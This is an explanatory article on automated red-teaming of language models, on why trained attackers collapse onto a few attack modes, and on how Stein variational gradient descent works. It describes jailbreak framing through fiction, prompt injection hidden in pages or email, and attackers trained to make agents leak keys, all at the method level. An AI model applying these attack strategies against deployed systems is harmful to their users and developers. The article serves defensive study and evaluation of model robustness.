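# Can Stein variational gradient descent keep automated red-teaming of language models from collapsing onto a few attack modes?

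## What is automated red-teaming, and what is an attack mode?

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before someone else does. For a large language model, a program that writes text in response to text, the attack is usually a prompt that gets the model to produce something it shouldn't, such as instructions for a crime, a user's private data or a wrong answer. People first did this by hand, which is slow and takes skill. Automated red-teaming uses a program, often a second language model, that can write and try thousands of prompts.

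These programs tend to find one kind of prompt that works and keep producing it, which is known as mode collapse. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) is a statistical method that moves a set of points towards high-scoring regions while pushing them apart, so it might prevent this collapse.

### Tokens, embeddings and the probability of a text

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. For each token, the model stores an embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers that gives the token's position in a space. Tokens that occur in similar contexts usually have nearby embeddings. Other models turn a whole text into a single embedding. Researchers then compare two texts by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and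 0 when they are at right angles.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, its probability is 0.01. This product becomes tiny for long texts, so people usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

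### The red-teaming loop

In each round of the loop, the attacker writes a prompt, the tested model replies, and the judge, usually a classifier or another language model, scores how harmful or faulty the reply is. The attacker receives that score as a reward and is updated so that high-scoring prompts become more likely in the next round. Many systems use reinforcement learning to adjust the attacker's weights. Others keep the weights fixed and give the attacker a record of what worked and what didn't.

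Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the loop at very large scale. Their attacker at OpenAI started from the weights of GPT-5.5. In each round it gets a scenario, such as an agent about to read a web page, and a goal, such as making the agent leak a key. It tries drafts on the tested model, looks at the results and submits a final attack. Reinforcement learning then updates both models, rewarding the attacker for succeeding and the tested model for resisting while still finishing its task. The attacker gets no reward if its attack changes something that a real attacker couldn't reach. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of the finished attacker's attacks and kept the stronger half to evaluate it.

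### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an attacker is its attack success rate, the share of prompts whose replies the judge counts as failures. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses this definition. Others use the same name for different measures. Wallace and colleagues, for example, report the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, which tends to rise with more attempts per scenario.

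The number of tries can greatly change the measured success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison that gave one method 392 tries per request and its rival only one. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, of working at least once in 392 tries. They also sent 160 unmodified requests, with no attack applied, to the model Llama 2 7B, 50 times each with a very random sampling setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a failure. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with a single try.

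Judges make mistakes too. If a model truly fails on a share α of prompts, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. One measures 46% and the other 60%, only because the judge errs in different directions.

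### Attack modes

Even a perfectly measured success rate leaves something out. Imagine testing a model on arithmetic, and suppose it goes wrong for three unrelated reasons:

- It loses the carry in long sums such as 99,999,997 + 5.
- It reads the French "quatre-vingt-dix" as 80 when it should be 90.
- It agrees with the user when the user suggests a wrong answer first.

Each of these is an attack mode, a group of successful prompts that work in the same way and are separated from other groups by prompts that fail. You could turn a long sum into a short one in French by shortening it digit by digit and then translating it, but the model would answer most of the intermediate prompts correctly.

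Now suppose one attacker sends 1,000 long sums and gets 950 wrong answers, while another sends 1,000 questions of many kinds and gets 400 wrong answers spread over the three modes. The first attacker has the higher success rate, 95% against 40%, but a developer who relied on that attacker alone would fix the carrying errors and release a model that still agrees with any wrong answer the user suggests.

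Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, define the search target as the set of prompts whose replies meet some criterion of harm. An attack mode is then a separate region of that set, though it is less certain that real attacks form separate regions. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, study prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads during a task. They conjecture that working injections lie in dense regions, one per technique, which overlap where techniques combine and are otherwise separated by gaps that small edits rarely cross. They present this as intuition for their design, not a proven property. When their program only reworked a single starting attack, 99% of its successes kept a technique from that attack. This fits the conjecture but is weak evidence for the gaps, because the program had instructions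 to keep the same style.

### Why coverage matters

Coverage is the number of attack modes, or different ways to break a model, that an attacker finds. Nobody has a full list of modes, so researchers count something similar, such as the techniques in a catalogue. Damianakis and Psounis use a catalogue of 34 injection techniques. On a benchmark of tool-using agents, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning broke 84.1% of scenarios, and its successes covered 21 techniques. Their own program, which works through the catalogue one entry at a time, broke 42.9% and covered 31. The program may have an advantage because it works from the same catalogue used to measure it, although they labeled every attacker's successes from the text alone. With 98 successes from each attacker, the gap narrowed to 22.9 techniques for the program against 16.5 for the trained attacker.

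*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a different stand-in for an attack mode, which is a distinct combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and the injection's location. When the system only followed up weaknesses it already suspected, it had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 combinations. When it only explored, its success rate fell to 40.0%, but it found 81 combinations.

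Success and coverage don't always conflict. The same system with both halves running reached 52.4% and 96 combinations, and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that its more successful attackers also appeared to be more diverse. The success rate alone doesn't show whether coverage is broad or narrow, which is why *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks as well.

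Coverage matters in evaluation because robustness is about the worst case. A test that covers only some classes of technique can overestimate the lowest survival rate across all classes but cannot underestimate it. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one technique. The general attacker had evidently not fully exploited that technique.

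Coverage matters for safety training because developers train the next model on the attacks they find. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, added attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker to the training data of a small model. The new attacks clustered on two templates. After training, the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the success rate of one unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, found that models trained on their more varied attacks also resisted attacks from other reinforcement-learning attackers.

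### Maximising reward and sampling from a density

Attackers narrow partly because people usually train them to maximise expected reward, the average score over the prompts they write. In the arithmetic example, suppose that long sums fool the model 95% of the time and the other two modes 90% of the time. The attacker with the highest average writes only long sums, because any French sum would lower its average. But a red team hardly cares about the difference between 95% and 90%. Zhao and colleagues likewise treat prompts with harm scores of 0.96 and 0.83 as equally worth finding.

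The alternative is to sample: to write each prompt with a probability that depends on its reward, so that good prompts come up often and slightly less good ones still come up. This needs a target density, the probability distribution that the sampler is meant to reproduce. ("Density" strictly belongs to continuous spaces, but people use the word for texts too.) The natural choice here is the reward-tilted density:

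p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

x is a prompt, and p_ref(x) is its probability under a reference language model, typically the attacker before any training. This factor keeps the prompts close to natural text. The reward r(x) is the judge's score, averaged over the tested model's possible replies. The exponential makes the second factor positive and turns differences in reward into ratios of probability. The temperature β sets how strongly the density favours high rewards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by Z, its sum over all possible prompts, gives the actual probabilities. Nobody can compute Z directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of length 20.

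To see what β does, suppose 99.9% of the reference model's prompts are ordinary ones with reward 0, and the three arithmetic modes share the remaining 0.1% equally. The samples then divide as follows.

| β | Ordinary prompts | Long sums (reward 0.95) | French numbers (0.90) | Suggested answers (0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.2% | 41.0% | 24.9% | 24.9% |
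| 0.01 | about 0% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

At β = 1 the sampler hardly attacks, and at β = 0.01 it is nearly a maximiser. So sampling alone doesn't guarantee coverage, which also depends on the temperature and on p_ref. If French sums were 100 times rarer in the reference model, their share at β = 0.1 would drop from about 25% to 0.3%.

The reference factor can easily outweigh the reward. Lee and colleagues, who use a slightly more general density with a second temperature on p_ref, show two grammatical prompts with nearly the same harm score whose reference terms differ by a factor of more than 10²⁴. They warn that a very small β makes the attacker produce unnatural text that gets a falsely high score from the judge, while too much weight on p_ref gives natural prompts that do no harm.

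Maximising and sampling are also closer relatives than they first appear. Most reinforcement-learning attackers don't maximise the reward alone. They subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero only when the two are the same. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the identity that matters here. For an attacker with distribution π,

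expected reward − β · KL(π‖p_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖p)

where p is the reward-tilted density. The term β · log Z doesn't depend on π, so the left side is largest when the last divergence is zero, which happens exactly when π = p. The best possible attacker under the penalised goal is therefore a sampler from the reward-tilted density.

Such attackers might still collapse, for either of two reasons. The first is that the optimum itself is narrow when β is small, as the table shows. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the expected-reward term, and argues that the penalty only counteracts this pressure and so needs careful tuning. The second is that training may never reach the optimum. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) point out that even methods designed to match a target distribution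 can become unstable and collapse when they estimate Z badly.

### Gradients of the log-density

A gradient is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, together with how steep the rise is. On a hillside it points straight uphill. The log-density gradient is the same thing for the logarithm of the target density, and for the reward-tilted density it is

∇ log p(x) = ∇ log p_ref(x) + (1/β) · ∇r(x)

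One term points towards more natural text and the other towards higher reward. Z disappears because log Z is the same for every x, so its gradient is zero. This means you can follow the gradient without computing the sum that defines Z, which would be infeasible.

The drawback is that the gradient is local. For a bell curve of width 1 centred at 3, the log-density gradient at 2 is 1, which points towards the centre. Adding a second, equally tall bell curve at −3 changes the gradient at 2 by less than 0.0001. A point that follows the gradient from 2 will therefore settle at 3, with practically no information about the other peak.

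Gradients also require a continuous space, and tokens are discrete, with nothing halfway between "seven" and "eight". Their embeddings have a midpoint, but it may not correspond to any token. SVGD uses the target density only through its log-density gradient, so applying it to prompts requires either searching a continuous space, such as embeddings, or finding a substitute for the gradient.

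## Why do automated attackers collapse onto a few modes?

An attacker can collapse even when its training works as intended. The simplest case is a binary reward, which is 1 when the judge counts the reply as a failure and 0 otherwise. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that all attackers that always succeed have the same average reward. One might repeat a single long sum, while another uses long sums, French numbers and suggested answers equally often. The average reward doesn't favour either attacker, so the result depends on where training starts and what the attacker happens to sample.

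The KL penalty breaks this tie. As β approaches zero, the best attacker approaches the reference model with its unsuccessful prompts removed. If the reference model writes French sums half as often as long sums, so does the best attacker.

That result assumes the attacker can represent any distribution, which a real network can't. Dymetman argues that a small β then favours narrow attackers, and gives an example with five possible prompts, three of them successful. One attacker succeeds 93% of the time and spreads its successes exactly as the reference model does. Another succeeds 98% of the time but puts 88% of its output on a single prompt. The narrow attacker's KL divergence from the reference model is higher by about 0.78, so it scores lower when β is large. When β is below about 0.06, its success rate, five percentage points higher, outweighs the extra KL penalty.

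Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) warned in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone unavoidably collapses a language model's distribution. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained one small model to make another write toxic text. When they didn't reward differences between prompts, the attacker wrote little except the words "would" and "you", and it never got a toxic reply. When they did, about 31% of the target model's replies were toxic.

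### Training reinforces what the attacker has already sampled

Most of these attackers learn by policy gradients, which make prompts that beat the average reward more likely and the others less likely. The difference between a prompt's reward and the average is its advantage. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses a simplified attacker that picks directly from a list of outcomes. If outcome i has probability p_i and advantage a_i, then

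d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

The left side is the speed at which i pulls ahead of j. Suppose the attacker writes long sums 20% of the time and French sums 10% of the time. Both always work, and everything else fails. The average reward is then 0.3, so both modes have an advantage of 0.7. The right side is 0.14 − 0.07, so long sums pull ahead even though they work no better than French sums. The difference between the two terms grows as their lead grows.

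The paper calls the resulting collapse inevitable. But with equal rewards it should slow down, because the average reward approaches 1 as failures become rare, and both advantages approach zero. The list also omits that a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on long sums may change how often it writes French ones.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines the optimum of the penalised goal instead of the path towards it. If training accounts for every successful output, each one gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. Common outputs gain more, but the ratio between outputs stays the same, so 20% and 10% might become 60% and 30%. The ratio changes when training accounts only for the successes it has sampled. A French sum that the attacker never wrote has an estimated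 reward of 0, as if it had failed, and rare prompts are the most likely to go unwritten.

How often this happens depends on how many prompts the attacker writes per update. Many recent attackers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the attacker writes a group of prompts for the same request and training compares each reward with the group's average. If all the rewards in a group are equal, that group changes nothing. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate the chance that a group does change the attacker but contains no example of a given rare mode:

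(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

N is the group size, μ is the chance that a prompt succeeds in any way, and τ is the chance that it belongs to the rare mode. The first term is the chance that the whole group misses the mode. The other two remove the groups in which every prompt succeeded or every prompt failed.

If 25% of an attacker's attempts succeed, including the 1% of all attempts that use a rare mode, a group of 2 has a 36% chance of updating the attacker without sampling that mode. The chance is this low because most groups of 2 have equal rewards and change nothing. It rises to 84% for groups of 16 and falls to 8% for groups of 256, because only much larger groups reliably include the rare mode.

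The missed mode can also become less likely. Probabilities sum to 1, so when training raises the probability of the successes it sampled, it can lower the probability of those it didn't. Plyusov and colleagues simulated this with 128,000 possible outputs, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct output rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on fewer of the correct outputs. Their other experiments were on mathematics, mazes and following instructions, not on red-teaming.

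Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found the same narrowing in a red-teaming attacker. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, to attack GPT-4.1, and it ended up framing almost every request as fiction, usually a thriller or crime novel. They then tried two ways of keeping its choice of tokens more random:

| Training | Attack success rate | Average embedding distance between attacks on the same request |
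|---|---|---|
| No change | 83.9% | 0.30 |
| Bonus for randomness | 73.4% | 0.34 |
| Updates rebalanced to keep randomness steady | 83.8% | 0.30 |

The bonus added some surface variety, such as documentaries and training courses, but the attacker still put each request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting. A stronger bonus produced incoherent text. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that collapse occurs at the level of strategies, not tokens. The reward reinforces whatever framing works reliably and provides no gradient towards strategies the attacker isn't using.

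### Attack Diversity Retention

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Chris Tava set out to reproduce this result and measured diversity after every update. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B, and the tested model was Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests. A classifier gave each prompt a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it didn't. The attacker got no reward for variety, and the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.005. After every two attacker updates, Tava trained the tested model to refuse attacks that had worked. He did three runs, each with 24 attacker updates.

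To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 other requests. For a request b, d_b(u) is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between all pairs of its valid prompts after update u. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) is

ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

where update 0 is the untrained attacker. An ADR of 1 means that the prompts for a request are as spread out as they were at the start, and 0.75 means that they have lost a quarter of their spread. Tava decided before training to count diversity as reduced only if the whole 95% confidence interval was below 0.75 and the attacker still worked, which included a rise in success of at least ten percentage points.

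| Run | ADR after 8 updates | After 16 | After 24 (95% interval) | Attack success, untrained → after 24 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 4% → 85% | 81 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0% → 58% | 58 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0% → 77% | 77 |

Attack success here is the share of the 26 requests for which the attacker's first prompt worked on the original Phi-4-mini. All three runs met the criterion only at the end. Someone watching only the success rate would have seen a large improvement and missed the loss of more than a third of the spread.

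Diversity rose at first in two of the runs. In run 1, ADR reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. It didn't fall below 0.75 in any run until updates 10 to 12. This fits the account of GRPO above, since early on only about 4% of attacks worked and most groups had equal rewards. By the end, about 40% worked and 89% of groups had mixed rewards. But ADR tracked the number of updates about as closely as it tracked attack success, so the narrowing might have come from longer training rather than from success.

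The most common kind of successful attack changed during training. Tava sorted the successful attacks into seven families by their embeddings. Of the untrained attacker's 20 successes, 65% asked for the content in a different format and none used fiction or a hypothetical. Over the last three updates, 16% of successes asked for a different format and 63% used fiction or a hypothetical, so a head start can't be the whole explanation. Fiction may have worked more reliably, or the tested model may have learned to refuse the other attacks sooner. A run against a tested model that never changed would help separate these explanations, but Tava doesn't include one.

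The runs also ended with different mixes of successful attacks. At the last update, fiction and hypotheticals made up 79% of successes in run 1, while run 3 had four families with substantial shares, the largest at 32%. Yet their ADRs at that point were almost the same, 0.64 and 0.62. ADR measures how far apart the prompts are, not how many modes remain.

The drop may be smaller than these runs suggest. Tava decided to stop partly for budget reasons, but only after the intervals at update 22 were below 0.75 in every run. ADR fluctuates (in run 1 it rose back from 0.66 at update 16 to 0.83 at update 18), so stopping when it is low can exaggerate the fall. All three runs also used the same 26 requests, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other requests.

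The attacks also got longer, roughly doubling in length in two runs, and even the untrained attacker's longer prompts had embeddings that were closer together. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, the final values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, with intervals that reached above 0.75 but stayed below 1. Diversity on these requests therefore almost certainly fell, but whether it fell by at least a quarter is less clear.

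### When correct sampling looks like collapse

So far the attacker has failed to keep modes that it should have kept. But even a perfect sampler can return ten prompts of the same kind if the reward-tilted density is narrow, as it was at β = 0.01 in the earlier arithmetic example. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the ratio between any two outputs under that density. Z cancels, which leaves

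p(x₁)/p(x₂) = p_ref(x₁)/p_ref(x₂) · exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β)

Suppose two attack modes have equal probability under the reference model, and every prompt has reward 0.9 in the first mode and 0.6 in the second. At β = 0.1, the first mode is e³, or about 20, times as likely as the second. Out of ten successful samples, an average of 0.5 come from the second mode, and about 62% of the time none do. At β = 0.5, the first mode is only about 1.8 times as likely, and about 3.5 of the ten samples come from the second on average.

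The reference model can change these numbers a lot:

| Second mode under the reference model | Its share of ten samples at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times rarer than the first | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Equally common | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Ten times more common | 3.3 | 8.5 |

In the last row, the two modes are equally likely at β = 0.3/log 10, or about 0.13. The sampler produces the common mode more often above that value and the higher-reward mode more often below it. If the rewards are equal, the ratio between the modes is the same as in the reference model for any β.

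Raising β evens out the two modes but also makes attacks rarer. The table doesn't show this because it counts only samples that land in one of the two modes. Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic example, that 99.9% of the reference model's prompts are ordinary ones with reward 0, and that the two modes share the rest equally. At β = 0.1, about 81% of samples are attacks. At β = 0.5, only about 0.5% are, so you would need over 2,000 prompts to get ten attacks.

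In practice people use much smaller values. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common, and Tava used 0.005. Rewards in Tava's experiment were 0 or 1, so a mode that works 90% of the time has an average reward of 0.9. If the penalty weight acts as β does in the formula, that mode should end up about 10²⁶ times as likely as one that started out equally common but works 60% of the time. The attacker probably didn't get near that optimum in 24 updates, but training was pushing it towards essentially one mode unless several worked almost equally well.

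GX-Chen and colleagues also ran a harmless test in which they asked a small language model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only 1 or only 2. Most settled on 1, which was more likely before training. The reference model's preference for 1 can explain some of that, but it can't explain a run that settles on 2. Such a run has moved away from the training target, because with equal rewards the target density still gives 1 the higher probability.

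### Telling the causes apart

An attacker might write only long sums because its target density is concentrated on them, because its judge doesn't reward the other failures, or because its sampler misses modes in the density. The output looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

If you already have a few prompts from each mode, you can check the target density by scoring them with the judge, calculating their probabilities under the reference model, and putting both into the ratio formula. If the formula gives 20 to 1, a better sampler will only reproduce that ratio more accurately. To change the ratio, you have to change β, the reward or the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that every output above a quality threshold has the same target probability. Many runs of the number test then gave 1 and 2 about equally often. In a drug-design test, the same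 change produced somewhat more good molecules but no clear increase in the number of distinct kinds. That isn't too surprising, since the method equalises the probabilities of individual outputs, not modes, so a mode with a thousand prompts still gets a hundred times the share of a mode with ten.

A faulty judge is harder to notice, because every score the attacker receives looks normal. In a second experiment, Casper and colleagues trained attackers to make the same model, GPT-3, state falsehoods, but used two different judges. They trained one judge on an existing collection of true and false claims. It classified toxic nonsense as false, so the attacker learned to write toxic nonsense. They trained the other judge on 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements, which people had labeled as true, false or neither. The attacker that used this judge wrote prompts about American politics.

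Kwon and colleagues describe a similar trap, in which toxicity classifiers score gibberish at around 0.2 or 0.3 and the attacker gets stuck producing it. More variety doesn't fix this, because the attacker could find many kinds of gibberish. People have to read some of the replies, including those the judge scored as harmless.

The sampler is at fault when the judge rewards French sums, the target density gives them a fair share, and the attacker still doesn't write them. Larger groups can help, and so might methods that train the attacker to match the density directly, such as generative flow networks (GFlowNets). SVGD's repulsion is meant to correct this fault, although SVGD can itself collapse when there are many dimensions. The repulsion doesn't correct faults in the judge or the density. If the density favours one mode over another by 20 to 1, ten SVGD particles that match it as closely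 as possible will leave the second mode with one particle or none.

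## How does SVGD move a set of particles?

SVGD starts with n particles, each a point x with d coordinates in a continuous space, and moves them all a little at a time until the set resembles a sample from the target density. Liu and Wang (2016) introduced it in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* for Bayesian statistics, where the target density describes how plausible each setting of a model's parameters is, given some data. In red-teaming, a particle could be the embedding of a prompt, and the target could be the reward-tilted density.

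### How a small move changes the KL divergence

SVGD tries to lower the KL divergence between q, the density of the particles, and p, the target density:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)]

E_q means the average over points drawn from q. If p is the reward-tilted density, this is the same quantity that an attacker with a KL penalty minimises, by the identity given earlier. So SVGD has the same ideal result as ordinary penalised reinforcement learning, but it moves a set of points instead of adjusting a network's weights.

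Suppose every point moves slightly:

x → x + ε φ(x)

φ(x) is the direction and speed of the move at x, and ε is a small number. The move changes both logarithms in the KL divergence. The value of log p at the point rises by about ε ∇log p(x) · φ(x), which is positive if the point moves uphill. The value of log q falls by about ε ∇·φ(x), where ∇·φ(x) is the rate at which the move spreads nearby points apart. Spreading points out makes their density thinner. Adding the two changes gives the rate at which the KL divergence falls:

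E_q[∇log p(x) · φ(x) + ∇·φ(x)]

Suppose the target p is a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so ∇log p(x) = −x. Let the particles have mean 0 and variance s², and let φ(x) = x, which moves every particle away from 0. The KL divergence then falls at a rate of 1 − s². Spreading the particles out therefore lowers the divergence if they are too bunched up (s² < 1) and raises it if they are already too spread out (s² > 1). At s² = 1, the rate is zero. In general, when q equals p, the rate is zero for every well-behaved φ. This is called Stein's identity, after the statistician Charles Stein.

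### The best direction

To find the φ that lowers the KL divergence fastest, you have to limit its size, because doubling φ doubles the rate. One option is to limit its average squared length over the particles. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (Liu, Mackey and Oates, 2026) shows that the best φ is then proportional to ∇log p(x) − ∇log q(x). This φ moves particles toward higher target density and away from places where they are already dense. But ∇log q(x) requires a smooth density, which a finite set of particles doesn't have.

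Liu and Wang get around this by restricting φ to the function space of a kernel. A kernel k(x, y) gives the similarity of two points. Its function space consists of sums of bumps,

φ(y) = Σ_i a_i k(z_i, y)

and the limits of such sums. Each z_i is the centre of a bump and each a_i is a vector. The squared size of φ is Σ_i Σ_j (a_i · a_j) k(z_i, z_j).

In this space, you can get the value of φ at x by taking the inner product of φ with the bump centred at x. (An inner product is the equivalent for functions of the dot product of two vectors.) The rate above depends only on the values and slopes of φ, so it is also an inner product, between φ and one fixed function:

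φ_best(y) = E_q[k(x, y) ∇log p(x) + ∇_x k(x, y)]

For vectors of a fixed length, the dot product with a given vector is largest when both point the same way. The same holds here, so the best direction is φ_best, up to its scale. Its formula no longer contains the troublesome ∇log q(x) and depends on q only through an average, which you can estimate from particles.

If the particles move along φ_best, the KL divergence falls at a rate equal to the squared size of φ_best. This size is called the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD), and for suitable kernels it is zero only when q equals p.

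### The update

Replacing the average over q with an average over the n particles gives the SVGD update:

φ(x_i) = (1/n) Σ_j [k(x_j, x_i) ∇log p(x_j) + ∇_{x_j} k(x_j, x_i)]

The part with ∇log p is the attraction term, which moves particles towards high density. The part with the gradient of the kernel is the repulsion term, which pushes similar particles apart. The whole algorithm is short:

1. Choose n starting particles.
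2. Calculate ∇log p at each particle.
3. Calculate the kernel and its gradient for each pair of particles.
4. Move all the particles at once, from x_i to x_i + ε φ(x_i).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the particles barely move.

Liu and Wang use the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/h), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The number h sets the bandwidth. With this kernel, particle j pushes particle i directly away from itself by

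(2/h) (x_i − x_j) k(x_j, x_i)

before the division by n. The push is strongest at a distance of √(h/2) and fades on both sides. At distance zero there is no push at all, so two particles that start in the same place get identical updates and never separate. Duplicates in the starting set stay duplicates.

The attraction term gives each particle a weighted average of all the particles' gradients. This follows from restricting φ to sums of kernel bumps, which are smooth, so nearby particles have to move in similar ways. The averaging helps a particle on a flat part of the density, such as a prompt whose reward doesn't respond to small changes, because its neighbours' gradients can still move it. But a particle's own gradient has a weight of only 1/n, so an isolated particle climbs n times more slowly than it would if it were the only one. Liu and Wang set the step sizes with AdaGrad, which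 takes larger steps where past updates were small and should offset some of the slowdown.

The update doesn't need the normalising constant Z, which drops out of ∇log p as explained earlier. For the reward-tilted density, you can substitute the gradient given earlier and multiply everything by β:

β φ(x_i) = (1/n) Σ_j [k(x_j, x_i) (∇r(x_j) + β ∇log p_ref(x_j)) + β ∇_{x_j} k(x_j, x_i)]

The repulsion has a weight of β relative to the reward. At β = 0.001, a common value in reinforcement learning, it is very weak, and the particles mostly move toward higher reward. This is correct behaviour, since the density is narrow at that temperature. Multiplying the repulsion by a number c > 1 would give more variety, but only by changing the target from p to the flatter p^(1/c). For the reward-tilted density, this raises β by a factor of c and also flattens p_ref, which makes less natural text more likely.

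With a single particle, k(x, x) = 1 and the repulsion is zero, so the update is just ∇log p(x), which is ordinary hill-climbing and ends at a nearby peak. Liu and Wang count this as an advantage because a single good setting of the parameters often predicts well, but a red team using one particle would get only one attack.

### One step by hand

This example again uses a standard normal target, with two particles at 0.5 and 1.5, h = 2 and a step size of 0.1. The kernel value for the pair is exp(−1/2) = 0.607. Each particle's direction is half the sum of the three contributions in its row.

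| Particle | Own gradient | Neighbour's gradient × 0.607 | Repulsion | Direction | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.500 | −0.910 | −0.607 | −1.008 | 0.399 |
| 1.5 | −1.500 | −0.303 | +0.607 | −0.598 | 1.440 |

Both particles move toward the peak at 0, and the gap between them grows from 1 to 1.041. The attraction term alone would have shrunk the gap to 0.980. The particle at 0.5 moves faster, even though its own gradient is weaker, because its neighbour's steep gradient contributes to its update and the repulsion between them also pushes it toward 0.

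Continuing with the same settings gives these positions:

| Steps | SVGD | Hill-climbing without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.399 and 1.440 | 0.450 and 1.350 |
| 10 | −0.197 and 1.108 | 0.174 and 0.523 |
| Many | −0.741 and 0.741 | 0 and 0 |

By step 10, the push has carried one particle over the peak and down the other side. The two particles eventually settle where attraction and repulsion cancel. They end up at different points, but their variance is 0.55, while the target's is 1.

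### Choosing the bandwidth

The final positions depend on h. Setting the update to zero in this example shows that the particles settle at −a and a, where

a² = (h/4) log(1 + 4/h)

At h = 0.1 this gives a variance of 0.09, because the particles repel each other only when they are very close. As h approaches zero, the repulsion vanishes and each particle climbs the density independently. At h = 20 the variance is 0.91, which is better, but the particles take longer to converge because nearly the same push acts on both. A very wide kernel can only shift, stretch or gently bend the whole set, which is enough to match the width of one bell curve but not the details of a density with several modes.

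Liu and Wang choose h with what people call the median rule,

h = med²/log n

where med is the median distance between pairs of particles. At that distance the kernel value is exp(−log n) = 1/n, so the n particles together contribute a weight of roughly 1. A particle's own gradient also has a weight of 1, so the two influences are about equal. SVGD recalculates h at every step, which makes the kernel wider when the particles spread out. In the example, the rule would start with h = 1.44 and end with particles at −0.833 and 0.833, a variance of 0.69. The convergence results below assume a fixed kernel, so strictly speaking they don't cover this rule.

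With n particles, each step needs n gradients and about n² kernel values. A hundred particles form only 4,950 pairs, and comparing two lists of numbers takes little compute. The gradients usually take much more, particularly if each one requires a pass through the tested model and the judge. Liu and Wang say that a few hundred particles can be enough, and suggest using a random subset of particles in the sum when there are many more.

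### Independent restarts and Langevin sampling

A simpler way to get several answers is to run hill-climbing from several starting points. These runs don't exchange information, so nothing stops them from ending at the same peak. In the earlier arithmetic example, if 90% of starting points lead to long sums, ten independent runs will all end at long sums about 35% of the time.

Liu and Wang's first test shows that interaction can help particles reach more than one peak of a distribution. Their target combined two bell curves of width 1, with one third of the probability centred at −2 and two thirds at 2. They started 100 particles around −10, far to the left of both peaks. Independent hill-climbers would all have stopped at the nearer peak. The SVGD particles reached both, presumably because particles gathering at the first peak pushed some of the others onwards.

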